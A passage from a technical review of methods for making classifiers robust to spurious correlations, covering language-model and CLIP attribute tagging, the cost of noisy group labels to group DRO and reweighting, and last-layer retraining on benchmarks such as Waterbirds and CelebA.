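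Zhou and colleagues first made the imbalance worse by removing texts with a given concept unless they belonged to the more common class. For the food concept in CeBaB, the bias of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, rose from −0.7 to 14.9 points. Across the review datasets, average accuracy on texts with the concept fell from 79.4% to 74.3%.

They then balanced the data for the eight concepts whose original bias exceeded one point. One method removes examples of the more common class, and another keeps the examples but masks the ten words most strongly associated with the concept. The table shows the bias in points.

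| Dataset and concept | Original data | Examples removed | Words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon shoes, size | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Amazon shoes, colour | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Amazon shoes, style | 11.6 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| IMDB films, acting | 3.7 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| IMDB films, comedy | 2.5 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| IMDB films, music | 12.1 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Yelp, food | 3.4 | −0.9 | 2.0 |
| Yelp, service | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
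| Average size of the bias | 4.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Removing examples reduced the average bias by about 30%. Part of this reduction may be chance, because concepts selected for high bias tend to be ones whose first measurement was too high. Accuracy on texts with the concept barely changed on average, from 79.2% before the removal to 79.4% after (it rose for four concepts and fell for four), although Zhou and colleagues write that the lost data harmed accuracy. Adding reviews from the rarer class into which ChatGPT had inserted the concept reduced the average bias further, to 2.7 points.

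Masking helped least, which suggests that the classifier had learned more than ten words per concept. For colour, the masked words included "teal", "maroon" and "camel", but many other colours remained. Zhou and colleagues did not directly compare taggers, however, and a long list of colour words might tag shoe reviews about as well as ChatGPT does.

They also did not report worst-group accuracy or use group DRO, so their study does not show how close retraining with tags from a language model comes to retraining with true labels. It does show that such tags can reduce a classifier's reliance on a concept.

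### Where the attribute begins

The wording of a prompt determines which texts a model labels as having an attribute. For example, UNMASK's list of negation words, which includes "not" and contractions such as "don't", matches 31.6% of contradictions in MultiNLI, while the benchmark's four words match only 16%. Llama 2 must have followed the benchmark's definition fairly closely, because a tagger that counted every ordinary negation would disagree with the benchmark on far more contradictions than Llama 2 did. A developer who asked only about "negation" could get quite different groups.

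PfR prompts for a single word, which causes a similar problem for identities. A comment that compares Muslims with Christians can receive only one of the two tags, although the human labels allow both. The three published prompts also leave out LGBTQ identities, one of the benchmark's eight identity categories.

People also disagree about where this boundary lies. When Klu and Sethi asked annotators to mark identity terms and name their category, agreement was about 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Highlighting the matches from the word list raised it to 0.76 and cut the time per judgement from 82.5 to 45.5 seconds. Some of that agreement may come from annotators accepting the same suggestions.

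Language models may draw the boundary of a label differently from human annotators, even when given the same question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, gave language models the question and definitions that CivilComments annotators had used for toxicity. By majority vote, the annotators labeled 7.6% of comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 22% toxic and Qwen2.5-7B labeled 57%. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), ChatGPT likewise found more targeting language than experts or crowdworkers did.

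### When the annotator shares the classifier's bias

Like image taggers, language models can rely on the same misleading cues as the classifier. Yue and Vance found that the word "you" is one such cue. Among comments that people had judged non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with at least four second-person words. A single human annotator flagged 6% and 10%. All seven language models in the study had this bias. Haiku labeled a friendly recommendation to read an article toxic when it was worded with "you", but not when it was worded with "they".

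Ordinary classifiers have learned the same cue. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, removing frequent uses of "you" lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 40 points for both BERT and RoBERTa. This is an upper limit on the effect of "you" alone, because the edits often removed other patterns too.

Yue and Vance studied class labels, so their results are only indirect evidence about attribute tags. A word search can tag comments that contain "you" and avoids the problem. The risk is greater for an attribute that calls for a similar judgement, such as whether a comment is confrontational. A language model might tag friendly replies as confrontational because they contain "you", and the groups would then divide comments by pronoun instead of tone.

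A model whose labels agree better with human labels overall can still have errors concentrated in one group of texts. When Yue and Vance made each model flag as many comments as people did, Haiku's ratings agreed with the human labels better than those of Gemma, an open model (0.31 compared with 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet toxicity rose in deeper replies according to Haiku's labels and fell according to both Gemma's and the human labels. Haiku's errors were concentrated in deeper replies because those replies contain the word "you" more often.

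A check on hand-labelled texts should therefore give the tagger's accuracy separately for each combination of class and attribute, as Setlur and colleagues' worst-group figures for Llama 2 do. Zhou and colleagues' 90.4% is not broken down this way, so readers can't tell from it whether ChatGPT missed "service" mostly in negative reviews.

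## How much worst-group accuracy do wrong group labels cost?

If a tagger gets 5% of the Waterbirds backgrounds wrong at random, about half of the inferred group "waterbird on land" is mislabeled. The group contains about 53 waterbirds on water and 53 of the 56 real waterbirds on land. The inferred group "landbird on water" is also about half wrong, with about 175 landbirds on land and 175 that really are on water.

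Two measures describe such a group. Recall is the share of real minority examples that the tagger finds, and precision is the share of the inferred minority group that is real. If a class has $m$ minority and $M$ majority examples, and the tagger is wrong with probability $p$, recall is $1-p$ and precision is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,m}{(1-p)\,m + p\,M}$$

For waterbirds on land, precision is 84% at an error rate of 1%, 50% at 5% and 32% at 10%, while recall stays at or above 90%. Precision is lower for rarer groups.

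### What balancing does with wrong labels

*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) works out how errors in group labels affect subsampling and reweighting. The analysis assumes two classes of equal size and a binary attribute. Each of the two minority groups makes up a share $q$ of the data, and each majority group makes up $\tfrac12 - q$. Every attribute label is wrong with the same probability $p$, regardless of the example.

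1. An inferred minority group keeps $(1-p)q$ of the data from the real minority group and gains $p(\tfrac12 - q)$ from the majority group. Its apparent share is therefore
$$q' = (1-p)\,q + p\left(\tfrac12 - q\right)$$
2. Balancing gives every inferred group a quarter of the total weight. It multiplies the inferred minority group by $1/(4q')$ and the inferred majority group by $1/\big(4(\tfrac12 - q')\big)$.
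3. Most real minority examples are in the inferred minority group, but a share $pq$ of the data has moved to the inferred majority group. Adding the two parts gives the real minority group's share after balancing:
$$s = \frac{(1-p)\,q}{4q'} + \frac{p\,q}{4\left(\tfrac12 - q'\right)}$$

With clean labels, $s$ is 25%. At $p = 0.5$ the labels are random, so the inferred groups are already equal in size, balancing changes nothing, and $s = q$.

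The table shows the results for $q = 0.02$, in per cent. The last column gives the theory's predicted worst-group accuracy for an artificial dataset that Stromberg and colleagues use as an illustration.

| Wrong labels | Apparent minority share | Real minority share after balancing | Predicted worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 98.9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 20.1 | 98.6 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 11.1 | 97.4 |
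| 10 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 94.9 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 3.8 | 84.8 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 2.0 | 46.4 |

The shares follow from counting alone, but the accuracies need further assumptions:

- The features of each group spread symmetrically around the group's mean, and the spread is the same for all groups.
- The difference between the two classes is the same for both attribute values. It is also at right angles to the difference between the attribute values, once distances are measured relative to the spread.
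- The classifier is linear, minimizes a squared loss and has unlimited data.

Let $D$ be the distance between the classes and $A$ the distance between the attribute values, both relative to the spread. Worst-group accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2 - cA^2}{2\sqrt{D^2 + c^2A^2}}\right), \qquad c = \frac{1 - 4s}{1 + 2s(1-2s)A^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the features, here a normal distribution. The number $c$ measures how much the classifier relies on the attribute. It is zero when the groups are balanced. In the illustration, $D$ is about 4.6 and $A$ about 15.8. Under these assumptions, subsampling and reweighting have the same worst-group accuracy, which falls steadily to that of ordinary training as $p$ rises to one half.

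When 5% of the group labels are wrong, the minority group's share falls by more than half, but accuracy falls by only 1.5 points (last two columns of the table). The drop in accuracy is small because the classes are far apart in this example and a share of 11% is enough to keep the classifier from relying much on the attribute. With harder classes or rarer groups, accuracy would start to fall at a lower rate of wrong labels.

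### Random errors on the benchmarks

On real datasets, Stromberg and colleagues trained each network in the ordinary way, then refitted its last layer on half of the validation set after randomly flipping some of that half's attribute labels. They tuned on the other half, which kept its true labels.

They compared balancing with their own method, RAD, which uses no attribute labels for fitting:

1. Fit a linear classifier on the network's features, with a penalty strong enough to set most weights to zero. The few features that survive tend to be those that reflect the spurious attribute.
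2. Treat the examples that this classifier gets wrong as the minority.
3. Refit the last layer on all examples, multiplying the loss of the minority examples by a tuned factor.

This is similar to JTT but applies only to the last layer. Using a penalty in step 1 that shrinks all weights without setting them to zero lowered RAD's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 83.5% to 68.4%.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The middle columns show the share of wrong attribute labels, which does not affect the last two columns.

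| Dataset and balancing method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | RAD | Balanced classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, subsampling | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 83.5 | 74.5 |
| CelebA, reweighting | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 83.5 | 73.9 |
| MultiNLI, subsampling | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 65.5 |
| MultiNLI, reweighting | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Waterbirds, subsampling | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 91.4 |
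| Waterbirds, reweighting | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 91.4 |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, RAD overtakes group balancing at some point between 5% and 10% wrong group labels. The paper's abstract gives 5%, but at that level RAD beats only one of the two balancing methods on each dataset. The exact point is also uncertain because subsampling on CelebA with 10% wrong labels reached only 76.4% in a separate set of runs in the appendix, compared with 83.0% in the main results.

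As label errors increase, the benefit of reweighting by group shrinks fastest on MultiNLI. With clean labels, reweighting by group gives 9.3 points higher worst-group accuracy than balancing the classes alone, but a 5% label error rate removes 5.1 of those points. On CelebA, the same error rate removes 3.6 of 12.2 points. Lower precision in the inferred groups may explain the difference. According to the precision formula, at a 5% error rate, 55% of the CelebA validation images inferred to show blond men actually do, while only 30% of the MultiNLI validation pairs inferred to be entailed pairs with negation actually are.

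Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds hardly changes, even when a fifth of the labels are wrong, because the validation set already has balanced backgrounds. It has 133 waterbirds on each background, so if a tenth of the tags are wrong, about 13 images move in each direction and the inferred groups stay the same size. Balancing these groups keeps the real backgrounds evenly split. In the formula, $q = 0.25$, so $s$ is 25% for every $p$. Even random tags would therefore do well. DFR and LADDER both refit the last layer on this set, so their Waterbirds results are very weak evidence of the quality of the group labels.

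CivilComments is also a weak test of how much wrong group labels lower worst-group accuracy. In the same experiments, balancing the classes alone gave a worst-group accuracy of about 81.5%, at least as high as balancing by group with clean labels, so using group labels gave no improvement that labeling errors could reduce.

### Which tagging error belongs in PfR's guarantee?

Setlur and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee for PfR, which runs group DRO on tags from a vision-language model or a language model. With high probability,

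$$\text{worst-group error} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(CK/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \text{tagging error}$$

where $C$ measures how flexible the classifier is, $K$ is the number of groups, $n$ is the number of examples and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. They interpret the first term as the error of group DRO with true labels. If the guarantee held, 5% of wrong tags would add about five points of worst-group error.

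The theorem uses the tagging error averaged over all examples. But its proof first derives two error rates within a single group: the share of the real group that the tagger puts elsewhere, and the share of the inferred group that does not belong. It then replaces both with the average tagging error, which is not valid when groups differ greatly in size. In the count at the start of this section, the average error is 5%, but the two rates for waterbirds on land are 5% and 50%. Together they would add 55 points to the bound, making it nearly useless. Using the tagger's error on its worst real group would not help, because that is also 5% here.

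The version with the average error can fail badly in an extreme case. Suppose the tagger is wrong only on the 56 waterbirds on land and tags them all "water", so that 1.2% of all tags are wrong. A classifier that misclassifies only those 56 images has an error of 56 out of 1,113, or 5%, on the inferred group "waterbird on water" and zero on the other inferred groups. Adding the tagging error to that 5% gives about 6%, but the classifier's real worst-group error on these images is 100%.

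A simple count gives a bound that does hold. Let $e$ be the classifier's error rate on the inferred minority group. In the worst case, the classifier misclassifies every real minority example that the tagger missed, and all its errors within the inferred group fall on real members. The error on the real group is therefore at most

$$(1 - \text{recall}) + e \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

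With 5% random errors in the group labels on Waterbirds, the classifier's error rate on the real group is at most 5% plus 1.9 times $e$, its error rate on the inferred group. If it gets 5% of the inferred group wrong, it gets at most 14.5% of the real group wrong. Low precision does little harm as long as the classifier does well on the whole inferred group, but the bound guarantees nothing about the examples that the tagger missed.

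### Why PfR loses so little on Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, PfR's worst-group accuracy was only about two points below that of group DRO with true labels, even though 3.7% of PfR's tags were wrong. If those errors had been random, only 58% of the images it inferred to be waterbirds on land would actually have been waterbirds on land. The explanation for DFR does not apply to PfR, because PfR trains on the original training set, where the backgrounds are far from balanced.

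One reason is that the class labels remain correct. A waterbird on water that is put in the wrong group is still labeled a waterbird, so training on it does not teach the classifier anything false. It only takes up weight that should have gone to a waterbird on land.

Group DRO can also make up for much of this dilution. With 5% random errors, the inferred group "waterbird on land" is half real, and the inferred group "waterbird on water" is almost entirely real. Their average losses are roughly

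$$\hat L_{\text{land}} \approx \tfrac12 L_{\text{land}} + \tfrac12 L_{\text{water}}, \qquad \hat L_{\text{water}} \approx L_{\text{water}}$$

The losses of the two inferred groups can be equal only if $L_{\text{land}} = L_{\text{water}}$, so when group DRO equalizes them, it also equalizes the losses of the real groups.

Fixed balancing always gives the inferred minority group a quarter of the weight, and real waterbirds on land get half of that. Group DRO can keep raising the group's weight while its loss stays high, up to all of the waterbird class's weight. Because half the group is on land and half on water, the classifier would then train on a balanced set of waterbirds. If more than 5% of the tags were wrong, even this would not achieve full balance, though the theory above suggests that partial balance is often enough.

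This argument assumes that labeling errors are random and that training loss reflects performance on new images. It does not hold if the network memorizes the few real minority examples.

### Errors that fall mostly on the minority group

Real taggers make more errors in some groups than in others. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li (2023) measured how often CLIP's background tags were correct in each Waterbirds group. The tags were less accurate in the two minority groups, landbirds on water (88.6%) and waterbirds on land (83.9%), than in the two majority groups, landbirds on land (97.3%) and waterbirds on water (98.3%).

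Given the group sizes, these figures mean that CLIP finds 47 of the 56 waterbirds on land and wrongly adds 18 waterbirds on water to that group. Its recall is 84% and its precision is 72%. The same number of errors spread at random would produce a larger but less pure group, with 97% recall and 63% precision.

Tagging errors do different damage in majority and minority groups. If 56 waterbirds on water are mistagged as being on land, all the real waterbirds on land stay in their group but get only half its weight. If 28 waterbirds on land are mistagged as being on water, their original group stays pure, but the classifier has half as many images to learn from and can memorize them more easily. If all 56 waterbirds on land are mistagged, the group disappears, although the tagger's average accuracy could still be almost 99%.

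The table compares results from different taggers to show how much purity matters in practice. It includes SSA, a method by Nam and colleagues that trains a tagger on a small set of true group labels. Recall and precision are for waterbirds on land, with precision calculated from the tagging accuracies and group sizes. The last two columns are worst-group accuracies after group DRO. All figures are percentages.

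| Source of the tags | Recall | Precision | Yes-or-no tags | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no labelled examples | 84 | 72 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| Tagger trained on the validation set | 93 | 63 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| SSA, whole validation set | 93 | 58 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| SSA, 5% of the validation set | 91 | 42 | 87.1 | 89.2 |
| Tagger trained on 5% of the validation set | 96 | 35 | 87.5 | 89.2 |

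Precision ranges from 35% to 72%, but worst-group accuracy with yes-or-no tags varies by less than two points. True labels gave 90.7%, with a spread of 0.9, so the wrong tags lowered accuracy by about two to four points in every row. The group with the highest precision, from CLIP, did no better than groups made up mostly of wrongly tagged examples but with higher recall. Five results are too few to separate the effects of recall and precision, but they are consistent with group DRO tolerating impure groups.

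Results on CelebA are similar. When Nam and colleagues used a tenth of the validation labels, their tagger correctly identified 83.6% of blond men and 95.1% of blond women. Because there are far more blond women than blond men, only about 1,160 of the 2,280 images labeled as blond men were labeled correctly. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.0% with the inferred labels, compared with 88.5% with the true labels, a difference close to the spread between runs.

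In Stromberg and colleagues' experiment, a group of similar purity lowered worst-group accuracy by two to four points on the same dataset. They used fixed balancing, and their half of the validation set contained only about 90 blond men, so each real example mattered more.

Which images end up in the wrong group may also matter. Ghosal and Li show Waterbirds images whose backgrounds contain both land and water. Of the CelebA faces whose gender Han and Zou's tagger got wrong, 91.7% were women, typically with short hair, and the rest were men, typically with long hair. On Waterbirds, the tagger often tagged water scenes with prominent trees as "land".

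Images mistaken for minority examples probably look like minority examples to the classifier too, so giving them extra weight may help correct it. Han and Zou consider these errors harmful for methods that resample the data, because the errors fill the inferred group of blond men with blond women. Both views may be right, since an image that resembles a minority example is a better substitute than a random image but still takes weight from a real minority example.

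### Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no tags

A tag of "water" gives no sign of whether the tagger was 51% or 99% sure. Ghosal and Li's method, PG-DRO, keeps the probabilities. For CLIP, they come from the similarity $s_a(x)$ between the image and the prompt for each attribute value $a$:

$$\hat P(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_a(x)/T}}{\sum_{b} e^{s_b(x)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ determines how decisive the probabilities are. A waterbird with a 70% probability of water then counts as 0.7 of an example in "waterbird on water" and 0.3 of an example in "waterbird on land". If $\hat q_{i,g}$ is example $i$'s share in group $g$ and $\ell_i$ its loss, PG-DRO minimizes

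$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g} \sum_i \hat q_{i,g}\, \ell_i + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde n_g = \sum_i \hat q_{i,g}$$

The second term, with a tuned constant $C$, emphasizes small groups because their training loss predicts their test loss less reliably. If every probability is 0 or 1, the method is the same as group DRO with this adjustment.

On Waterbirds, probabilities raised worst-group accuracy by 1.7 to 3.0 points in every row of the table above. On CelebA, the gain ranged from 0 to 1.9 points and was 1.0 point for CLIP's tags. Part of these gains may come from the adjustment for small groups. Setting $C$ to zero lowered PG-DRO's result on Waterbirds by 5.1 points, more than the entire gain from probabilities. Nam and colleagues do not list such an adjustment among the settings they tuned for SSA.

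With a tagger trained on the validation set, PG-DRO also beat group DRO with true labels on CivilComments, 73.6% to 69.1%, a lead larger than the spread between runs. One possible reason is that the benchmark's identity labels are majority votes among annotators who often disagreed, so a probability may describe a comment better than a yes-or-no label.

Probabilities help only if they reflect real uncertainty, so PG-DRO offers no benefit when the tagger is confidently wrong. In a simulation with 4,000 points, Ghosal and Li trained a tagger on 100 labelled examples and found that it was least certain in the minority groups, where uncertainty is most useful to PG-DRO. Small probabilities also add up in a large group. If CLIP gave each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water a 2% probability of land, they would together count as about 21 examples of waterbirds on land, a group with only 56 real members.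 The choice of temperature therefore matters, and a developer without labelled examples cannot check it directly.

### Labelling a few examples by hand

A small labelled set can train a tagger directly. In SSA, Nam and colleagues also let the tagger learn from unlabelled images:

1. Split the group-labelled images into two halves, one for training the tagger and one for checking it.
2. Train the tagger on its half. Once it is confident about an unlabelled training image, treat its own prediction as the label and train on that image too.
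3. Require 95% confidence for the smallest group. For the other groups, set the threshold so that each group contributes about the same number of images.
4. Divide the training set into three parts, and tag each part with a tagger trained on the other two. This keeps a tagger from confirming its own early mistakes.
5. Run group DRO on the tags.

The separate thresholds in step 3 counteract the tagger's bias towards large groups. With 5% of the CelebA validation labels, a single threshold produced a training set for the tagger in which 0.68% of the images were supposedly blond men. Separate thresholds raised the share to 29.5%.

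The thresholds raise recall but lower precision. With 10% of the labels, the share of blond men that the tagger identified rose from 76.4% to 83.6%, but its accuracy on blond women fell from 98.8% to 95.1%. As a result, the precision of the inferred group of blond men fell from about 79% to 51%. Nam and colleagues judge the thresholds by their effect on the tagger's worst group, which does not reflect this loss of precision. They do not compare worst-group accuracy after retraining with and without the thresholds.

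SSA needs few labels. On Waterbirds, it reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy with a tenth of the validation set, which gave the tagger 58 training images, six of them from the smallest group. True labels for the whole training set gave 89.2% in the same experiments. With half as many labels, SSA reached 87.1%, compared with 76.0% for JTT, which uses the labels only for tuning. On MultiNLI and CivilComments, 5% of the validation labels were enough to match group DRO with true labels.

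### Correcting for a known error rate

Hand-labelled examples also make it possible to estimate how often the tagger is wrong, and robust optimization under noisy groups builds that estimate into the training objective. Let $a$ be the share of real minority examples in the inferred minority group and $b$ their share in the inferred majority group of the same class. If the errors are random, each inferred group's loss is a mixture of the two real losses, and solving for the minority loss gives

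$$L_{\text{min}} = \frac{(1-b)\,\hat L_{\text{min}} - (1-a)\,\hat L_{\text{maj}}}{a - b}$$

When 5% of the tags on Waterbirds are wrong, $a$ is about 0.5 and $b$ is close to zero. If the waterbirds tagged as on land have a loss of 0.5 and those tagged as on water have a loss of 0.1, the waterbirds that are really on land have a loss of about 0.9. Training could then minimize the largest of these corrected losses. A more cautious version minimizes the worst loss over all group assignments consistent with the estimated error rate.

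The correction becomes unstable as precision falls. At 35% precision, it multiplies the inferred group's loss, and any random variation in that loss, by almost three. It is also wrong if the wrongly tagged images are unusually hard or easy. Because group DRO is already fairly robust to random errors, the correction may be more useful for fixed weights. Stromberg and colleagues mention that group weights can correct for noise as well as imbalance, but they use them only for imbalance in their experiments.

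### Finding the minority group without naming the attribute

More precise groups can also come from better inference, without a description or group labels. Han and Zou's method, GIC, compares the training set with a second dataset in which the groups have different sizes, such as the validation set. It trains a tagger to minimize

$$H(y, \hat a) - \gamma\, \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat a)\big)$$

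The first term is small when the predicted attribute $\hat a$ is closely associated with the class $y$ in the training data. The second term measures how much two distributions differ, and it favors an attribute whose association with the class changes in the comparison data. On Waterbirds, backgrounds meet both conditions, but the birds' own features don't meet the second because they indicate the class equally well in both datasets. If the comparison data have no class labels, GIC uses the network's features instead of the labels.

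GIC's recall for minority groups was above 60% on every benchmark and above 80% on CelebA and CivilComments. The table compares worst-group accuracy in per cent. Mixup blends pairs of images that have the same class but different attribute values, or the same attribute values but different classes.

| Groups and retraining method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of an ordinary classifier, group DRO | 75.6 | 77.2 |
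| GIC, group DRO | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| True groups, group DRO | 89.9 | 87.2 |
| GIC, Mixup | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| True groups, Mixup | 89.2 | 89.3 |

With group DRO, GIC's errors lower worst-group accuracy by ten points on Waterbirds and five on CelebA. With Mixup, they lower it by three points on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA. Han and Zou suggest that Mixup benefits when groups look alike. Blending a blond woman with a long-haired blond man produces an image that still looks like a typical blond woman, whereas blending her with a short-haired person of either gender changes the image more.

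Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, start from CLIP's image vectors and remove the part that corresponds to the class names. If the rows of $Z$ are the text vectors for "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", they multiply each image vector by

$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z$$

A linear classifier trained on what is left has to rely more on the background, so the examples it misclassifies should more reliably come from the minority groups.

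The next table shows how well this method, PPA, finds the 56 waterbirds on land. CA is an earlier method that uses the errors in CLIP's zero-shot predictions. Zhu and colleagues measured the results in the first three rows with the same CLIP model, and the last row follows from Ghosal and Li's tagging accuracies.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CA | 46.4 | 15.6 |
| JTT | 78.6 | 24.1 |
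| PPA | 80.4 | 44.3 |
| CLIP tags from a named attribute | 83.9 | 72 |

PPA's set is a little over half the size of JTT's but contains about as many of the real examples. Prompting CLIP about a named background does better still, but the precision figures may not be comparable. The last row counts only waterbirds, while an error set normally includes both classes. If Zhu and colleagues counted both, a perfect detector of minority examples would have a precision of only 23%, because it would also find the 184 landbirds on water.

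## Should the whole network be retrained, or only its last layer?

B2T retrains every layer, while PfR and LADDER fit only linear classifiers on top of fixed features. For a ResNet-50 with two classes, retraining every layer adjusts about 23.5 million parameters, while fitting a linear classifier adjusts about 2,000. When group labels are inferred, it is usually better to start by retraining only the last layer, because this needs fewer labels and a person can check a larger share of them. Retraining only the last layer fails if the features never captured the class, or if they mix the class with the spurious attribute.

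### What ordinary training leaves in the features

Last-layer retraining works only if the features are already good. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the features with the grey backgrounds described earlier. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey backgrounds. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the spurious attribute had made the features worse by only about two points of accuracy.

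They also built a harder test from images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious attribute, and whose bottom half showed the actual class. When the digit matched the class in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A logistic regression on their features could still recover the class when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched in only 99% of the training images, the regression worked well for all three kinds of image, so a few exceptions were enough for the network to learn the harder feature.

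### Retraining with few annotations

If the features are good, a small balanced set should be enough to refit the last layer. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how much minority data this takes. They started with a balanced CelebA set of 92 images per group and gradually replaced blond men with blond women, and they made similar changes to the other benchmarks. On average, keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the full gain.

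Balancing the classes accounts for part of this. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training set, but giving both classes equal weight raises their share to 2.9% without any group labels.

The same researchers developed SELF (selective last-layer finetuning), which chooses the examples for refitting without group labels. Its best version works as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and keep a copy from early in training.
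2. Run both copies on held-out examples and select those on which their predictions differ most.
3. Ask people for the class labels of the selected examples, which can be as few as 20.
4. Continue training the last layer on these examples, with balanced classes.

The two copies usually rely on the spurious attribute to different degrees, so they tend to disagree on examples where that reliance causes one of them to make an error. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

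| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, balanced classes | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last layer, balanced classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Last layer, a few random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| SELF | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| DFR, true groups | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

SELF comes within about three points of DFR on every benchmark, although it uses some true group labels for tuning. Retraining on random examples works surprisingly well on average, but its CelebA result has a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs, so with so few examples a single run can be far from the average.

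LaBonte and colleagues also held out 5% of the training set, trained the network on the rest and refitted the last layer on the held-out part, balancing the classes both times. On three of the four benchmarks, this beat training the whole network on all the data by up to 17 points, which they called a "free lunch". They could not explain the gain, since both parts had the same group imbalance.

Later work by some of the same researchers explains much of why last-layer retraining works. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the method raised worst-group accuracy sharply when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but did not improve on ordinary training when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the gains came from neural collapse, in which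 training squeezes the features of each class towards a single point.

The whole-network baseline was also weak. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* attributes the baseline's decline during training to upsampling. With better class balancing, the whole network reached 77.6% on CivilComments, which cut the last layer's lead from 19 points to about three. Refitting the last layer therefore seems to do little by itself. Most of the gain comes from better balance, which in a pipeline depends on the inferred labels.

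### When the features are mixed

The reproduction study by Le and colleagues gives the main evidence that retraining the last layer is not always enough. On skin-lesion photographs, DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, leaving about 80 of 2,048 features. Some of these responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion when there was no coloured patch in the picture, but to the patch when there was one. The last layer multiplies each feature by a single number, so it cannot keep a feature's response to the lesion while removing its response to the patch.

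The accuracies are weaker evidence that the spurious attribute survives. Before refitting, the network recognized 64.4% of malignant lesions without a patch and 65.0% of those with one, so the patches hardly affected its accuracy on malignant lesions. DFR raised these figures to 85.8% and 98.6%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Much of this shift seems to come from balancing the classes, because only 12% of the training images were malignant.

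The 98.6% could reflect a new shortcut. No malignant image in the collection had a patch, so Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some malignant images. If the pasted patches look different from real ones, the refitted layer could have learned to treat pasted patches as a sign of cancer. Le and colleagues also warn that the activation maps behind their analysis may be inaccurate.

LaBonte and colleagues found another possible limit of last-layer retraining. When they retrained the last layer on examples the classifier had misclassified, it still got most of them wrong, and all of them on MultiNLI. They conclude that such examples are too hard to learn without changing the features. Yet the retrained classifier reached 72.2% worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, slightly above DFR. Retraining the last layer can evidently improve accuracy on a minority group even when the layer doesn't fit the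 examples used to retrain it.

### Retraining every layer

Full fine-tuning can separate mixed features, but it also makes it easier for the network to memorize training examples. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* compared ways of balancing classes during full fine-tuning and found that, besides the collapse with upsampling and upweighting, subsampling can hurt worst-group robustness. On Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water. On CelebA, subsampling worked best because the class it cuts has no small group.

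The study also proposes a compromise that discards part of the larger class, for example until that class is three times the size of the smaller one, and then upsamples the smaller class. This worked best on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choice as using true worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

Larger networks improved worst-group accuracy only with suitable class balancing. Across models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, the gain was up to 12 points among networks that fitted the training set perfectly and up to 40 points among those that did not. With unbalanced classes or the wrong balancing method, larger networks did no better or did worse, most clearly on CivilComments.

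After full fine-tuning, the minority group's features within each class still nearly always had a larger variance, measured along the direction in which they varied most, than the majority group's, even when the classes were balanced.

These experiments did not use inferred groups, but a large network can also memorize the few real minority examples when the groups are inferred. It can memorize wrong class labels too, such as the wrong diagnoses that Oakden-Rayner found among chest X-rays without a drain.

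A last layer can also overfit. It has more weights than DFR's balanced Waterbirds set has images, so it could probably fit every image perfectly. This is one reason DFR penalizes large weights.

### Which examples need tags

Balancing all of CelebA's training data requires tagging 162,770 images. DFR can work with half the validation set, about 9,900 images. The balanced set is much smaller still, but building it requires tagging the blond people to find the men among them.

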